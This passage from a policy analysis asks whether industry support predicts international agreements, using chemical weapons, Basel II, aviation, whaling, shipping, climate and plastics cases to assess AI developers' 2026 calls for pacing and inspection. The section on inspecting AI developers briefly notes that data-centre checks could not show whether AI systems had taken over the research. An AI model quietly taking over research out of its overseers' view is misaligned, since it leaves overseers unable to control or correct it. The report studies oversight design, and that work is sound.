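In all three cases, governments had begun work before companies took a firm position, and the companies mainly affected how strong the inspections were. Their endorsement also came long before an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature 63 months after the CMA's endorsement and 40 months after the Canberra conference, and both gaps are well outside a 24-month window.

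The position scale puts chemical and drug companies at the same step, step five, because both accepted binding international rules with some inspection. Yet the chemical weapons talks produced a treaty and the biological weapons talks collapsed. Drug companies had agreed to investigations that would happen only after an accusation and would probably never affect most of them. Chemical companies had agreed to routine visits and then asked for more plants to be included. A forecaster should therefore record whether an AI developer accepts regular inspections of its own sites or only investigations after something has gone wrong.

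### What AI developers would have to open

Chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons, so the treaty protected their ordinary business in exchange for some paperwork and visits. Frontier AI developers that accepted inspectors would be helping to enforce restrictions on their main product. But drug companies did not make weapons either, and they still refused routine visits, so valuable secrets can be enough to make companies resist a treaty that bans nothing they sell.

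An AI developer's most valuable secret is its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Much of the company's spending goes into producing them, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. In this they resemble a drug company's bacterial strain. Training records are also sensitive because they show which methods worked, which could save a competitor months of experiments.

Data centres should be easier to inspect than training records. Inspectors could compare the chips and power use they observe with the work the company has declared, much as nuclear inspectors look for missing material. This would show whether some computing was unexplained, but not whether a declared training run had produced a dangerous capability or whether AI systems had taken over the research.

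To answer those questions, inspectors would need records and tests. AI is closer to biology in this respect, because a company could delete or alter a log as easily as a weapons maker could clean a fermenter, unless equipment outside the company's control had recorded the run as it happened. Earlier agreements suggest ways to limit what inspectors learn. Inspectors could read records on the company's premises without taking copies, and company staff could run the tests while inspectors watched. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, only the inspected side could operate the measuring devices.

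The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit in September 2026 could serve as trial inspections, which were common in the chemical industry and rare in the drug industry. They would be a limited test, because a company can choose evaluators it trusts, whereas an international team might include Chinese inspectors. Anthropic has argued for years that the United States must keep its technology from China. The IAEA's rules would let the American government reject particular inspectors, but China could also reject American ones.

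The US government might also refuse inspections for its own reasons. It put military secrecy ahead of the chemical industry's proposal for wider inspections, and its biodefence work gave it a reason to reject the biological protocol whatever drug companies wanted. Frontier developers now seek defence contracts, so the same data centres could hold commercial models and classified work. A developer willing to give inspectors full access to its records could still need the government's permission to let them in.

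## Industry support that ended in weak rules or none

Chemical companies supported international inspections, and governments then agreed to a strict treaty. Large banks, airlines and whaling companies also accepted international limits, but those limits cost them little. Shipowners backed a worldwide charge on emissions in October 2025, and governments have since postponed it twice.

Company support is a false alarm if no agreement follows. If a weak agreement follows, the score depends on whether the forecaster counts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies supported 6 of 10 agreements and also supported rules in 6 of 40 cases where governments reached no agreement. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.15, or 4. Suppose also that 4 of the 10 agreements were weak and that companies supported 3 of those. If only strong agreements count, companies supported 3 of 6 agreements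 and supported rules in 9 of the other 44 cases, so the ratio falls to about 2.4.

### Banks and their own risk models

The Basel Committee is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, mostly from rich countries when it wrote these rules. Its 1988 accord set how much capital large banks should hold. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks generally want to hold less of it because it costs them more than borrowing. In 1998 the committee began replacing the accord and promised to at least maintain the overall level of capital. The new accord, Basel II, came out in 2004 and let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were, and so how much capital they needed.

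*From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) traces this change to the Institute of International Finance, a lobby for large American and European banks, which had asked for it since 1997. Studies by economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve cast doubt on whether banks' models were ready. The committee's first draft, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs, but by mid-2000 every member had accepted it.

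The institute knew the committee's plans early. A former committee chairman had helped found it, and its managing director was a close friend of the chairman who led most of the negotiations. Small banks learned what was happening from the second draft in 2001. A representative of American community banks said the models were "already set in stone" by then.

The committee's 2006 study found that required capital would fall by up to 26.7% for banks using the most advanced models and rise by 1.7% for banks on the standard method. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German loans and found that the models' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. They also found that banks systematically under-reported risk, especially the banks that gained most by doing so.

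Basel II had no legal force until national regulators adopted it, so it was on step three of the position scale, technical standards. Lall argues that getting involved early gives companies the most influence when the result needs no meaningful approval from a legislature. International AI standards of the kind OpenAI proposed in September 2026 could be vulnerable to the same influence. A treaty that needed the Senate's approval would give latecomers a chance to object, but it would be much harder to bring into force.

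### Airlines and offsetting

From 2012 the European Union tried to charge airlines, including foreign ones, for emissions on flights to and from Europe. The United States, China and others objected, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. In 2013 the airlines' main association, IATA, asked for a single worldwide scheme instead. Governments agreed on one in 2016 at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

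Under this scheme, called CORSIA, airlines may go on increasing their emissions if they buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. In its first years the amount each airline owes is:

offsets owed = airline's emissions × (sector's emissions − baseline) / sector's emissions

Airlines owe offsets under ICAO's scheme only if the whole sector's emissions exceed a baseline. Governments had set that baseline as the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. The pandemic then grounded much of the world's fleet, which would have lowered the baseline and made airlines pay more once flying recovered. IATA asked ICAO to use 2019 alone, and ICAO's council agreed in June 2020. As a result, no airline owed offsets for 2021, 2022 or 2023.

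In 2022 governments set the baseline for later years at 85% of 2019 emissions, which was stricter than using all of 2019 but looser than the original average would have been. Airlines had a reason to want a global scheme, because it could replace several regional ones. They also paid nothing under the scheme for its first three years.

### Whaling quotas

The 1946 whaling convention aimed to protect whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Its commission limited the yearly Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Whaling companies had developed the unit in the 1930s, when they agreed among themselves to produce less oil because prices had collapsed.

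The blue whale unit made sense for controlling the supply of oil, but it did not protect any particular species. Fleets could fill the whole quota with blue whales, the rarest and most valuable, for as long as they could find them. The International Whaling Commission also set one total for all countries, so fleets raced each other to catch as much as possible before the season closed. A government that disliked a quota could lodge an objection and then ignore the quota, and the inspectors on each factory ship came from the ship's own country.

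In the 1962–63 season the quota was 15,000 units, but the fleets could find only about 11,000, so the quota did not restrain them. By the early 1970s only a few hundred blue whales were left in the Antarctic, down from more than 200,000.

### The shipping industry's global rule

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, 63 states voted for a draft net-zero framework at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. It would have limited the emissions from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel, with tighter limits each year from 2028 to 2035. Ships that exceeded the limits would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping. Governments planned to add the framework to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, which would have made it binding.

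Much of the shipping industry supported the IMO Net-Zero Framework. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), whose member associations account for over 80% of the world's merchant fleet, had proposed a worldwide levy on emissions in 2021. Days before the final vote in October 2025, it joined container lines, ports, fuel suppliers and seafarers' unions in a declaration of support, according to Shipping Australia's *Global shipping industry reaffirms support for the IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025). The signatories feared a patchwork of national rules. Some of the largest oil tanker companies, however, had "grave concerns", as Shakil and Baertlein (2025) reported in *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan*.

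The American government had openly opposed the framework since at least August. In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, four cabinet secretaries called it a global carbon tax that would benefit China and threatened to retaliate if the framework passed. In October two of them listed possible penalties for countries that supported it, including port fees, visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on individual officials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025).

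On 17 October governments voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year without voting on the framework. Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called the vote, according to Offshore Energy (2025). Lloyd's List reported that Russia, China and the big oil exporters voted for delay, while EU countries voted against it. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, broke with the EU and abstained. China had openly supported the framework before the meeting, and some other states that voted for it in April also voted for delay, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

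The delay may have saved the framework from defeat. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority of the MARPOL parties that voted. In April, 57 MARPOL parties had voted yes, which would have been enough only if no more than 28 voted no. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), there was a strong possibility that the framework would have lost.

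Most governments still supported it in 2026. Liberia, Argentina and Panama proposed a weaker version without payments into the fund, according to Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*. Liberia and Panama have the world's largest ship registers, and states that together have more than half of registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing.

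After the delay, the companies asked for less. The ICS and the container lines' association had previously backed the framework as written. *Shipping Industry Presses for Global IMO Climate Deal* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 they and seven other associations asked governments to agree on global rules but did not endorse this text. Twelve days later, 107 shipping organisations asked for an alternative framework and wanted any global agreement to remove the need for regional rules (Schuler, 2026, *Shipping Coalition Calls for Alternative Global Climate Framework as IMO Talks Open*).

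Governments met in London that week and approved the outline of a compromise instead of adopting the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) described the compromise as weaker in several ways. It would begin with one set of limits instead of two, and it does not yet say what the limits would be. Companies that missed them could invest in cleaner shipping and might earn a return, so breaking the limits could be profitable. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), talks on a new legal text will begin in April 2027, and the rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

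The 2021 proposal was a false alarm if the window is 24 months. The October 2025 declaration could still prove a correct signal, because governments have until October 2027 to adopt a rule, though it would probably be weaker than the one the companies supported. The shipping case also supports the claim that industry positions respond to what governments do, since the associations dropped their endorsement of the framework after governments had failed to adopt it.

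### Telling strong rules from weak ones

Learning whether a rule worked can take years, but a forecaster can usually answer four questions about its design while companies are still lobbying for it: who writes the standard, who measures compliance, what happens to a company that doesn't comply, and whether newcomers bear more of the cost than established companies.

| | Basel II | CORSIA | Whaling quotas | Shipping framework |
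|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Supervisors, working closely with the largest banks | Governments, using the approach airlines asked for | Mostly whaling countries | Governments |
| Who measures | Banks, with their own models | Airlines, with outside checks | Inspectors from the fleet's own country | Ships report, national authorities check |
| Penalty | Up to national supervisors | Up to each country | Up to each country, which could also opt out | A charge for missing the limits |
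| Newcomers | Small banks lost ground to large ones | New airlines exempt at first | No extra cost | Cost depends on fuel, not on age |

*The Political Economy of Basle II*, a paper on the website of the G-24 group of developing countries, suggests another test. It recommends suspecting excessive influence when regulation applies far from the point where the market fails. The whaling quota failed this test because it limited the total supply of oil, while the danger was to particular species.

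None of these tests works alone. CORSIA exempted new airlines but was still not a strong scheme, and all four regimes used self-reporting. The penalty test seems the most useful, because only the shipping framework set a charge in the international rules themselves.

The shipping framework also shows the limits of the tests. It had the strongest design of the four, and the companies that supported it were accepting a real cost, but governments did not adopt it. Good results on the tests help rule out a weak agreement but are little help in predicting whether there will be any agreement. The American government's August 2025 statement was a much better guide to that than the industry's declaration.

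Checking whether companies endorse a specific text also helps. In October 2025 the shipping associations asked governments to adopt the framework. A year later they asked for "global rules", which almost any compromise could satisfy. Counting supportive statements would not have revealed this change.

### Does industry support make rules weak?

Basel II gives the best evidence that companies can weaken a rule, because researchers can compare the first proposals with the final text. The Basel Committee wanted a capital charge to cover the risks of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. It dropped the charge in September 2001 after the derivatives industry lobbied against it. Lall quotes a former committee member as admitting that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

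*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses leaked records to show how this influence may have worked. It collects the positions that regulators from five countries took on Basel II and its successor, Basel III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if its country's largest banks opposed it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where their combined market share was larger. The largest banks had the strongest effect on regulators who had worked at large banks. The Basel Committee decides unanimously, so one country's objection can weaken a rule for everyone. Of the 30 issues, 11 ended in delay, a weaker rule or no rule.

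Young (2012) disputes this account. *Transnational regulatory capture?* used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and found that lobbyists had unprecedented access but did not always get their way, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. The chemical industry also asked for wider inspections than governments wanted in 1991. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019), a review for the International Monetary Fund, concluded only that the evidence was consistent with capture, not that capture caused the weak rules.

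In the other cases, a weak rule may have been the only one available. Europe had tried a stricter charge on airlines and backed down. The Netherlands and Norway left the whaling commission in 1959 in a dispute over the Antarctic catch, so a much lower quota might have driven out more members. Shipping companies lowered their requests only after governments failed to adopt the stronger framework the companies had backed. Companies may also support a rule because it is weak, in which case their support predicts a weak rule without causing it.

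Weak rules can later become strong ones. Governments turned the ozone agreement's 50% cut into a full phase-out within three years. The whaling commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its capital requirements below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Haselmann and colleagues note that large banks had opposed such a floor, and that a senior German supervisor called it "a reasonable approach" in 2015 but argued against it a year later.

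International banking rules became stricter after the 2008 financial crisis. The International Whaling Commission acted after fleets had destroyed most of the Antarctic stocks and many countries without whaling fleets had joined. Tightening an AI agreement only after a disaster would defeat much of its purpose. The ozone agreement is a better model, but its stricter limits were affordable because companies found substitutes.

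### The tests applied to the AI companies' proposals

The self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning does badly on the first question because the companies would write the standards themselves. Amodei's November proposal for a federal law does better because Congress would write it. OpenAI's international standards would come from government institutes and industry bodies, much as Basel II did. Companies with early access to that process could shape the standards before smaller developers or other countries noticed.

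The main proposal on measurement is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that such monitoring works in banking only because governments require it. He predicts that evaluators paid much less than their colleagues would eventually want jobs at the company, and that those paid well by the company's backers would not be independent. The finding that former bankers were the regulators most likely to side with large banks makes this worry more plausible.

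On a good-faith reading, outside evaluators are a clear improvement on letting companies evaluate themselves, and Anthropic offered to start at once while asking governments to require the same of its competitors. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself is less persuasive, since in June Amodei asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models.

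That power would be a real penalty. The international proposals have nothing similar, since OpenAI's September standards would be optional for governments and its November limits on superintelligence had no stated penalty. This could be regulatory capture, with the companies asking for international rules that cannot hurt them, or good faith, with the companies asking for what Washington might tolerate after it rejected global rules outright. But a company acting in good faith would still have reason to describe the stronger rule it would accept if Washington changed its position.

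The harm to newcomers is the hardest to judge. OpenAI wants to exempt small developers, which is the opposite of what happened to small banks under Basel II. But pacing would still favour whichever company is ahead when the limits begin, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed them. An agreement could reduce this advantage by letting developers below the frontier catch up to a fixed level of capability before the limits applied to them.

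## Splits within an industry as a predictor

Limits on AI development would help some companies and hurt others, so the industry is unlikely to agree about them. Averaging the companies' positions hides such disagreement. If four companies all ask for technical standards, their average on the position scale is three. The average is also three if two of them reject all new rules and two ask for international inspection. But in the second case, governments that want binding rules have two allies in the industry, and it is harder to argue that the rules are impossible when two competitors accept them.

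A split within an industry is a plausible sign that a treaty is coming, and perhaps a better one than the industry's average position. But industries are often divided whether or not a treaty is coming. And when companies divide along national lines, the reluctant countries have tended to stay out of the treaty or stall the talks.

### Research on divided industries

Companies disagree about a rule because it costs them different amounts. Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*, calls this "business conflict". Companies that sell in many countries may prefer one international rule to many national ones, while those that sell only at home may see it as an extra burden. A company with better technology may welcome a standard its rivals will struggle to meet. Retailers can support rules whose cost falls on their suppliers, as European supermarkets did when they stopped selling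 genetically modified food against the wishes of biotechnology companies.

*Business power and conflict in international environmental politics* (Falkner, 2008) compares past international negotiations on ozone, climate change and agricultural biotechnology, so its evidence bears directly on treaties. But governments reached an agreement in all three cases, which means the comparison cannot show how often a divided industry ends up with no treaty. Falkner also rejects the idea that a split within an industry makes regulation inevitable.

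Economic theory is more exact about when a company gains from a rule that costs it money. In a standard model, two companies sell the same product and each decides how much to make. Suppose sales fall by one unit whenever the price rises by one. Let *a* be the highest price any customer would pay, and c₁ and c₂ what each company spends to make one unit. The first company's profit is:

profit₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9

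The first company gains from a rule only if the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as it raises its own. If *a* is 100 and neither company has any initial costs, each earns about 1,111. A rule that costs the first company 5 per unit and its rival 15 raises the first company's profit to 1,225 and cuts the rival's to 625. If the rule instead costs the first company 10 per unit, it cuts that company's profit to about 1,003, and both companies have reason to oppose it.

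A company is less likely to support a rule that does not cover some of its competitors. Suppose a US law binds only the three American companies in an industry of six. An American company gains only if the law costs its two American rivals, on average, more than three times what it costs the company itself. If a treaty binds all six, its five rivals' average cost only has to exceed 1.2 times its own. A company might therefore support a treaty but oppose the same rule as a national law, if it believes its foreign rivals would obey the treaty.

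Companies have acted on the same motive in American energy politics. The utility Xcel opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard hurt its competitors' older gas plants much more than its own business, and in 2007 it campaigned for a stricter one. When Congress considered a national limit on carbon emissions in 2009, BP, Alcoa, Duke Energy and Caterpillar belonged to a group whose draft became the model for the bill. Among 8,216 publicly traded American companies, those whose competitors were in places dependent on coal were more likely to lobby for the bill.

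The House of Representatives passed the 2009 bill, but the Senate never voted on it. Large companies in almost every sector were divided that year. Some gave campaign money only to Democrats on the committee that wrote the bill, and others only to Republicans. If splits are this common, they are weak evidence that a treaty will follow. For illustration, if industries were divided in 90% of cases that lead to a treaty and 70% of cases that do not, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, which is minimal by the medical standard.

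Trade policy offers much larger samples. Many countries both export and import the same kind of product, for example by selling expensive cars and buying cheap ones. This two-way trade tends to divide an industry, because its large exporters want open markets while smaller companies want protection. Cha and Osgood's *Firms, Trade Policy, and Special Interest Institutions*, a working paper since published in a journal, covers tariffs across 19 million combinations of country, product and year. In industries that mainly faced imports, going from almost no two-way trade to almost complete two-way trade was associated with tariffs 19–27% lower. The difference shrank to about 7% after controlling for each country's wealth, politics and other characteristics.

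The effect was stronger where companies could donate freely to political parties. Permissive donation rules went with higher tariffs in united industries but not in divided ones, presumably because the large exporters had the most money to give. This suggests that a split matters most when the companies that favour a rule are the powerful ones. However, Cha and Osgood measured the tariffs that countries normally charge, and inferred the divisions from trade patterns instead of observing them.

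Evidence on treaty commitments is less favourable. Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2018), in *Intra-Industry Trade, Global Value Chains, and Preferential Tariff Liberalization*, examined 61 trade agreements signed between 1995 and 2013, including the timetable for cutting each tariff. Two-way trade sped up the cuts little or not at all, and may have slowed them. Tariffs on parts and materials did fall faster than those on finished goods, probably because manufacturers wanted cheaper supplies. But the sample includes only signed agreements, so the study compares their strength and cannot be used to predict when governments will reach one.

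*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023), a study of American oil, electricity and car companies from the mid-1990s to 2020, distinguishes between "sincere" and "strategic" support for regulation. The distinction helps in interpreting any split within an industry. Support is sincere when a rule fits a company's commercial interests, usually because an earlier policy or a new technology has changed them. It is strategic when the company would prefer no rule but expects something worse, or fears being the last to object. Strategic support can quickly turn back into opposition when politics changes.

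### Climate: BP leaves the coalition

In climate policy, the same industries can be compared before and after a split. More than 40 companies and business associations founded the Global Climate Coalition soon after 1988. It contested climate science and paid for economic studies to support its case, as Brulle (2022) recounts in *Advocating inaction*. According to Falkner, no major company outside the young clean-energy industries called for a global limit on emissions during the talks on the 1992 UN climate convention. The convention set no binding limits on emissions.

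Insurers broke away first, openly supporting a strong protocol at a UN meeting in Berlin in 1995. Munich Re and Swiss Re, the two largest companies that insure other insurers, had warned in 1992 that climate change could eventually bankrupt their industry. The oil companies divided in October 1996, when BP's American subsidiary left the Global Climate Coalition. In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required industrialised countries to cut emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels.

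Industry was nearly united when governments adopted the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding limits, and divided when they adopted the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which did. This is the best evidence in the climate case that splits within an industry predict an agreement, but other things had changed too. A 1995 scientific assessment had strengthened the case that people were warming the planet, and American negotiators had begun to signal that they would accept mandatory targets. Governments had also agreed in Berlin, 18 months before BP's subsidiary left the Global Climate Coalition, to negotiate specific commitments within two years.

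BP did not ask for the treaty that governments signed. In *Climate Change Speech*, given at Stanford University in May 1997, BP's chief executive accepted that the risk of climate change justified precautions, but called drastic limits on emissions "surely wrong" (Browne, 1997). He promised to control BP's own emissions, expand its solar business and develop a voluntary trading system. BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, out of about 95 million including the fuel it sold, so his promise to control emissions covered less than a tenth of that total.

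Other oil executives still saw the speech as a betrayal. *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry* quotes one as saying, "He's out of the church." In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalled that other chief executives asked whether he had "lost the plot". BP's break was useful to governments mainly because a large oil company had stopped disputing the need to act.

The split also influenced the form of the agreement. *The Globalization of Carbon Trading* (Meckling 2011) describes a coalition of energy companies and manufacturers that promoted emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The coalition could not prevent mandatory limits, but it helped to get trading into the Kyoto Protocol and later helped to persuade a sceptical EU. Carbon markets were worth $144 billion by 2009, according to an overview of Meckling's *Carbon Coalitions*. Companies that break with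 their industry may accept a binding rule partly because they expect to help design it.

Some companies may also support an agreement because lenient policies at home protect them. *Market responses to global governance* argues that polluting companies can profit from an international agreement that keeps such policies in place. Its main example is European companies that received free emissions permits between 2005 and 2008. A company's endorsement of a treaty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its own government would require of it.

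### The United States and Kyoto

The oil companies had divided mainly by nationality. BP and Royal Dutch Shell became more conciliatory, while most American oil and coal companies continued to oppose binding targets. Genovese (2019) suggests that nationality and trade matter partly because polluting industries facing strong foreign competition find it harder to absorb the cost of climate agreements, which makes them the most sensitive to those agreements.

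American companies took their case to Congress. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries from specific commitments. The Kyoto Protocol exempted them, and President Clinton's government signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

The American opposition then began to split as well. Ford, DaimlerChrysler, General Motors and Texaco, some of the Global Climate Coalition's largest members, all left it between December 1999 and February 2000. But President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol in 2001, so the departures would have misled a forecaster who took them as a sign that American ratification was more likely. The coalition still had allies in the White House. According to official notes for a meeting between the coalition and Bush's under-secretary of state, Bush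 had rejected Kyoto "in part based on input from you".

The companies that still opposed the Kyoto Protocol had the US government's support, and those that had dropped their opposition did not campaign as hard for ratification. BP's break in 1996 was a good predictor of the protocol, but not of whether the United States would join it.

### Business support before Paris

Companies were much more supportive before the Paris Agreement of December 2015. In June that year six European oil companies, including BP, Shell and Total, published a letter asking governments to put a price on carbon. ExxonMobil and Chevron, the largest American oil companies, did not sign it. Oil companies were still split between Europe and the United States 18 years after Browne's speech.

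Governments reached the Paris Agreement anyway, but they had made it easier to accept. Kyoto had set mandatory caps for industrialised countries, whereas under Paris each country chooses its own contribution. E-International Relations' *Change of Players, Change of Game* credits this voluntary approach for the support of 195 countries. The approach also allowed the United States to join without a Senate vote, though the country has since withdrawn twice, in 2020 and in January 2026.

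The oil companies' letter came six months before the Paris Agreement, but the United States and China had already made a deal much more likely by announcing their climate targets together in November 2014. The letter was also a poor predictor of the treaty's content, because the agreement did not set the carbon price the companies had asked for.

### Plastics: buyers against producers

The talks on a plastics treaty are a clearer failure. In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. That September, the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a charity that promotes reuse and recycling, and the conservation group WWF launched the Business Coalition for a Global Plastics Treaty, whose members included Unilever, Nestlé and PepsiCo. The coalition asked for binding global rules that would phase out problematic products, set common standards for packaging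 design and make companies pay for dealing with the waste.

Most petrochemical companies, which make plastic from oil and gas, wanted the plastics treaty to focus on recycling and waste instead of limiting production. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers took a similar position. At talks in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, more than 100 countries supported a target for reducing production, but the meeting ended without an agreement. Another round in Geneva failed in August 2025, and by then the US government also opposed production limits. Governments met again in February 2026 but did little more than elect a new chairman, Julio Cordano of Chile, and still had no agreed text.

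The split among plastics companies was a poor predictor for two reasons. First, the companies asking for strong rules bought plastic rather than making it. They could pass much of the cost on to customers, and a rule that bound all their competitors would spare them the expense of acting alone, so their support was weak evidence that producers could tolerate limits. Second, the split had little effect on the opposing governments, because Saudi Arabia's main producers are largely state-owned and had no reason to break with the state.

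The negotiating rules then gave those governments a veto in practice. Several of them insisted on consensus and resisted a vote. Developing countries had overcome similar resistance on hazardous waste in 1994, partly by signalling that they would call a vote they could win. In the plastics talks, supporters outnumbered opponents but could not use their numbers to win a vote.

| Split | What followed | Time between them |
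|---|---|---|
| BP's American subsidiary leaves the Global Climate Coalition, October 1996 | Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets but without the United States | 14 months |
| Ford, General Motors and others leave, December 1999 to February 2000 | The United States withdraws from Kyoto in 2001 | No ratification |
| European oil companies ask for a carbon price, June 2015 | Paris Agreement, with targets that each country chooses | 6 months |
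| Consumer goods companies ask for binding plastics rules, September 2022 | No treaty within 24 months | No agreement |

In the two cases where a treaty followed, governments had already committed to a negotiating deadline. The plastics talks also had a deadline, without producing a treaty, so a deadline is not enough either. Together with DuPont's break from the European CFC producers, these cases suggest that a split helps most when a large producer breaks away and its own government is willing to use that producer's support.

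### The AI industry in late 2026

Four leading American developers have now endorsed slower progress. Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September 2026, and *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) agreed with him within 24 hours. Three of the four had been converging since the summer. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent testing before release and a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models, though they disagreed about how much power the government should have.

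The speed of the September endorsements fits what Vormedal and Meckling call a bandwagon effect, in which companies copy their peers to avoid being the last to object. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause and launched his own AI company the same year. Altman offered a larger sacrifice, saying that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public sale of shares. A similar sacrifice by Google or SpaceXAI would make their support easier to believe.

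Martin describes the companies' reluctance to slow down alone as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule could assure each company that its rivals would slow down too, so a developer might sincerely support a treaty while refusing to go first. But Martin also points to strong pressure from investors. AI stocks fell after the September statements, and a slowdown could affect the whole American economy because spending on AI equipment and buildings might reach 2.5% of output next year. Cheng (2026) likewise warned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

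A binding rule would affect these four developers and the rest of the industry in different ways:

| Company or group | Record so far | Likely effect of a binding limit with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Endorsed pacing | Would keep their lead, but would have to open their training records |
| SpaceXAI | Endorsed pacing; signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Gains if it is allowed to catch up |
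| Meta | Refused the EU code; spends heavily on state elections | Could lose its chance to catch up and some freedom to release models |
| Microsoft | Asked for licences in 2023; no clear request for international limits | Slower growth in cloud computing, but some protection for its stake in OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Lobbies for freedom to sell chips | Fewer sales, and tracking of the chips it does sell |
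| Andreessen Horowitz | Its founders fund a campaign for light regulation | Its startups could benefit from exemptions but lose access to strong open models |
| Open-weight developers | Generally oppose duties that are hard to meet after release | Might have to withhold their strongest models |
| Chinese developers | Voluntary safety commitments | Gain if the rules let them catch up; lose if the rules preserve the American lead |

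Meta accepted internal safety teams and outside auditors in December, so its silence in September does not prove opposition. It is still the most useful frontier developer to watch, because it has resisted even modest rules. Microsoft is harder to classify. It sells access to other companies' models, trains its own and provides the computing for both, so the same rule could help one part of the company and hurt another.

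Unlike the developers, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz would not need to let inspectors into a frontier laboratory, but both profit from rapid growth across the industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths. An exemption for small developers would not satisfy an investor who expects some of those developers to become large.

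Developers that publish their models' weights have the most practical objection to an agreement. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how they use it. An agreement could still limit training, which happens before release, but any rule that made developers responsible for later use would burden the developers of open models most. Governments may defend such companies as national champions. In late 2023 the French developer Mistral lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and the French government also opposed them.

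Chinese developers are even harder to separate from their government. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments, which put them on step two of the position scale. Their government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. But a company that depends on the state's approval is unlikely to ask publicly for foreign inspectors before the state does, so little can be inferred from its silence about what it would accept. If one did ask, Beijing would probably have already decided to accept them.

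### Which earlier split this resembles

The AI split favors a treaty more than the plastics split did in one respect: the companies asking for limits make the product that a treaty would restrict, and they include the industry leaders. When they say that outside evaluators can examine training without stopping the business, other developers will find it harder to call inspection impossible. BP was a smaller defector, since its operations and products together accounted for only about 1% of human carbon dioxide emissions.

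The comparison with DuPont fails because DuPont's support gave American negotiators an argument for a treaty they already wanted, while the White House in 2026 rejects global rules. The White House also rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, after several large companies had stopped opposing climate limits. The split among AI companies is more likely to help members of Congress who want a national law, especially after the Democrats' victories in November. A later president could also use it to argue for a treaty, but the companies' support might not last that long if it is only strategic.

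The companies are also more divided along national lines than their statements suggest. All four developers that endorsed pacing are American or belong to American companies, and Hassabis, Altman and Amodei want the United States to lead the system. Anthropic also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese companies could reasonably see limits on these terms as a way to preserve an American lead, much as American companies saw Kyoto as binding them while sparing developing countries.

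So far, the AI split looks most like the American split over Kyoto, and there is some risk that it will end like the plastics talks. An AI treaty would need fewer countries than either, but that would make a split along national lines harder to overcome. Supporters of the hazardous waste ban could adopt it without the United States, but a treaty on frontier AI would be nearly useless without both the United States and China.

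## Why a company would want binding international rules

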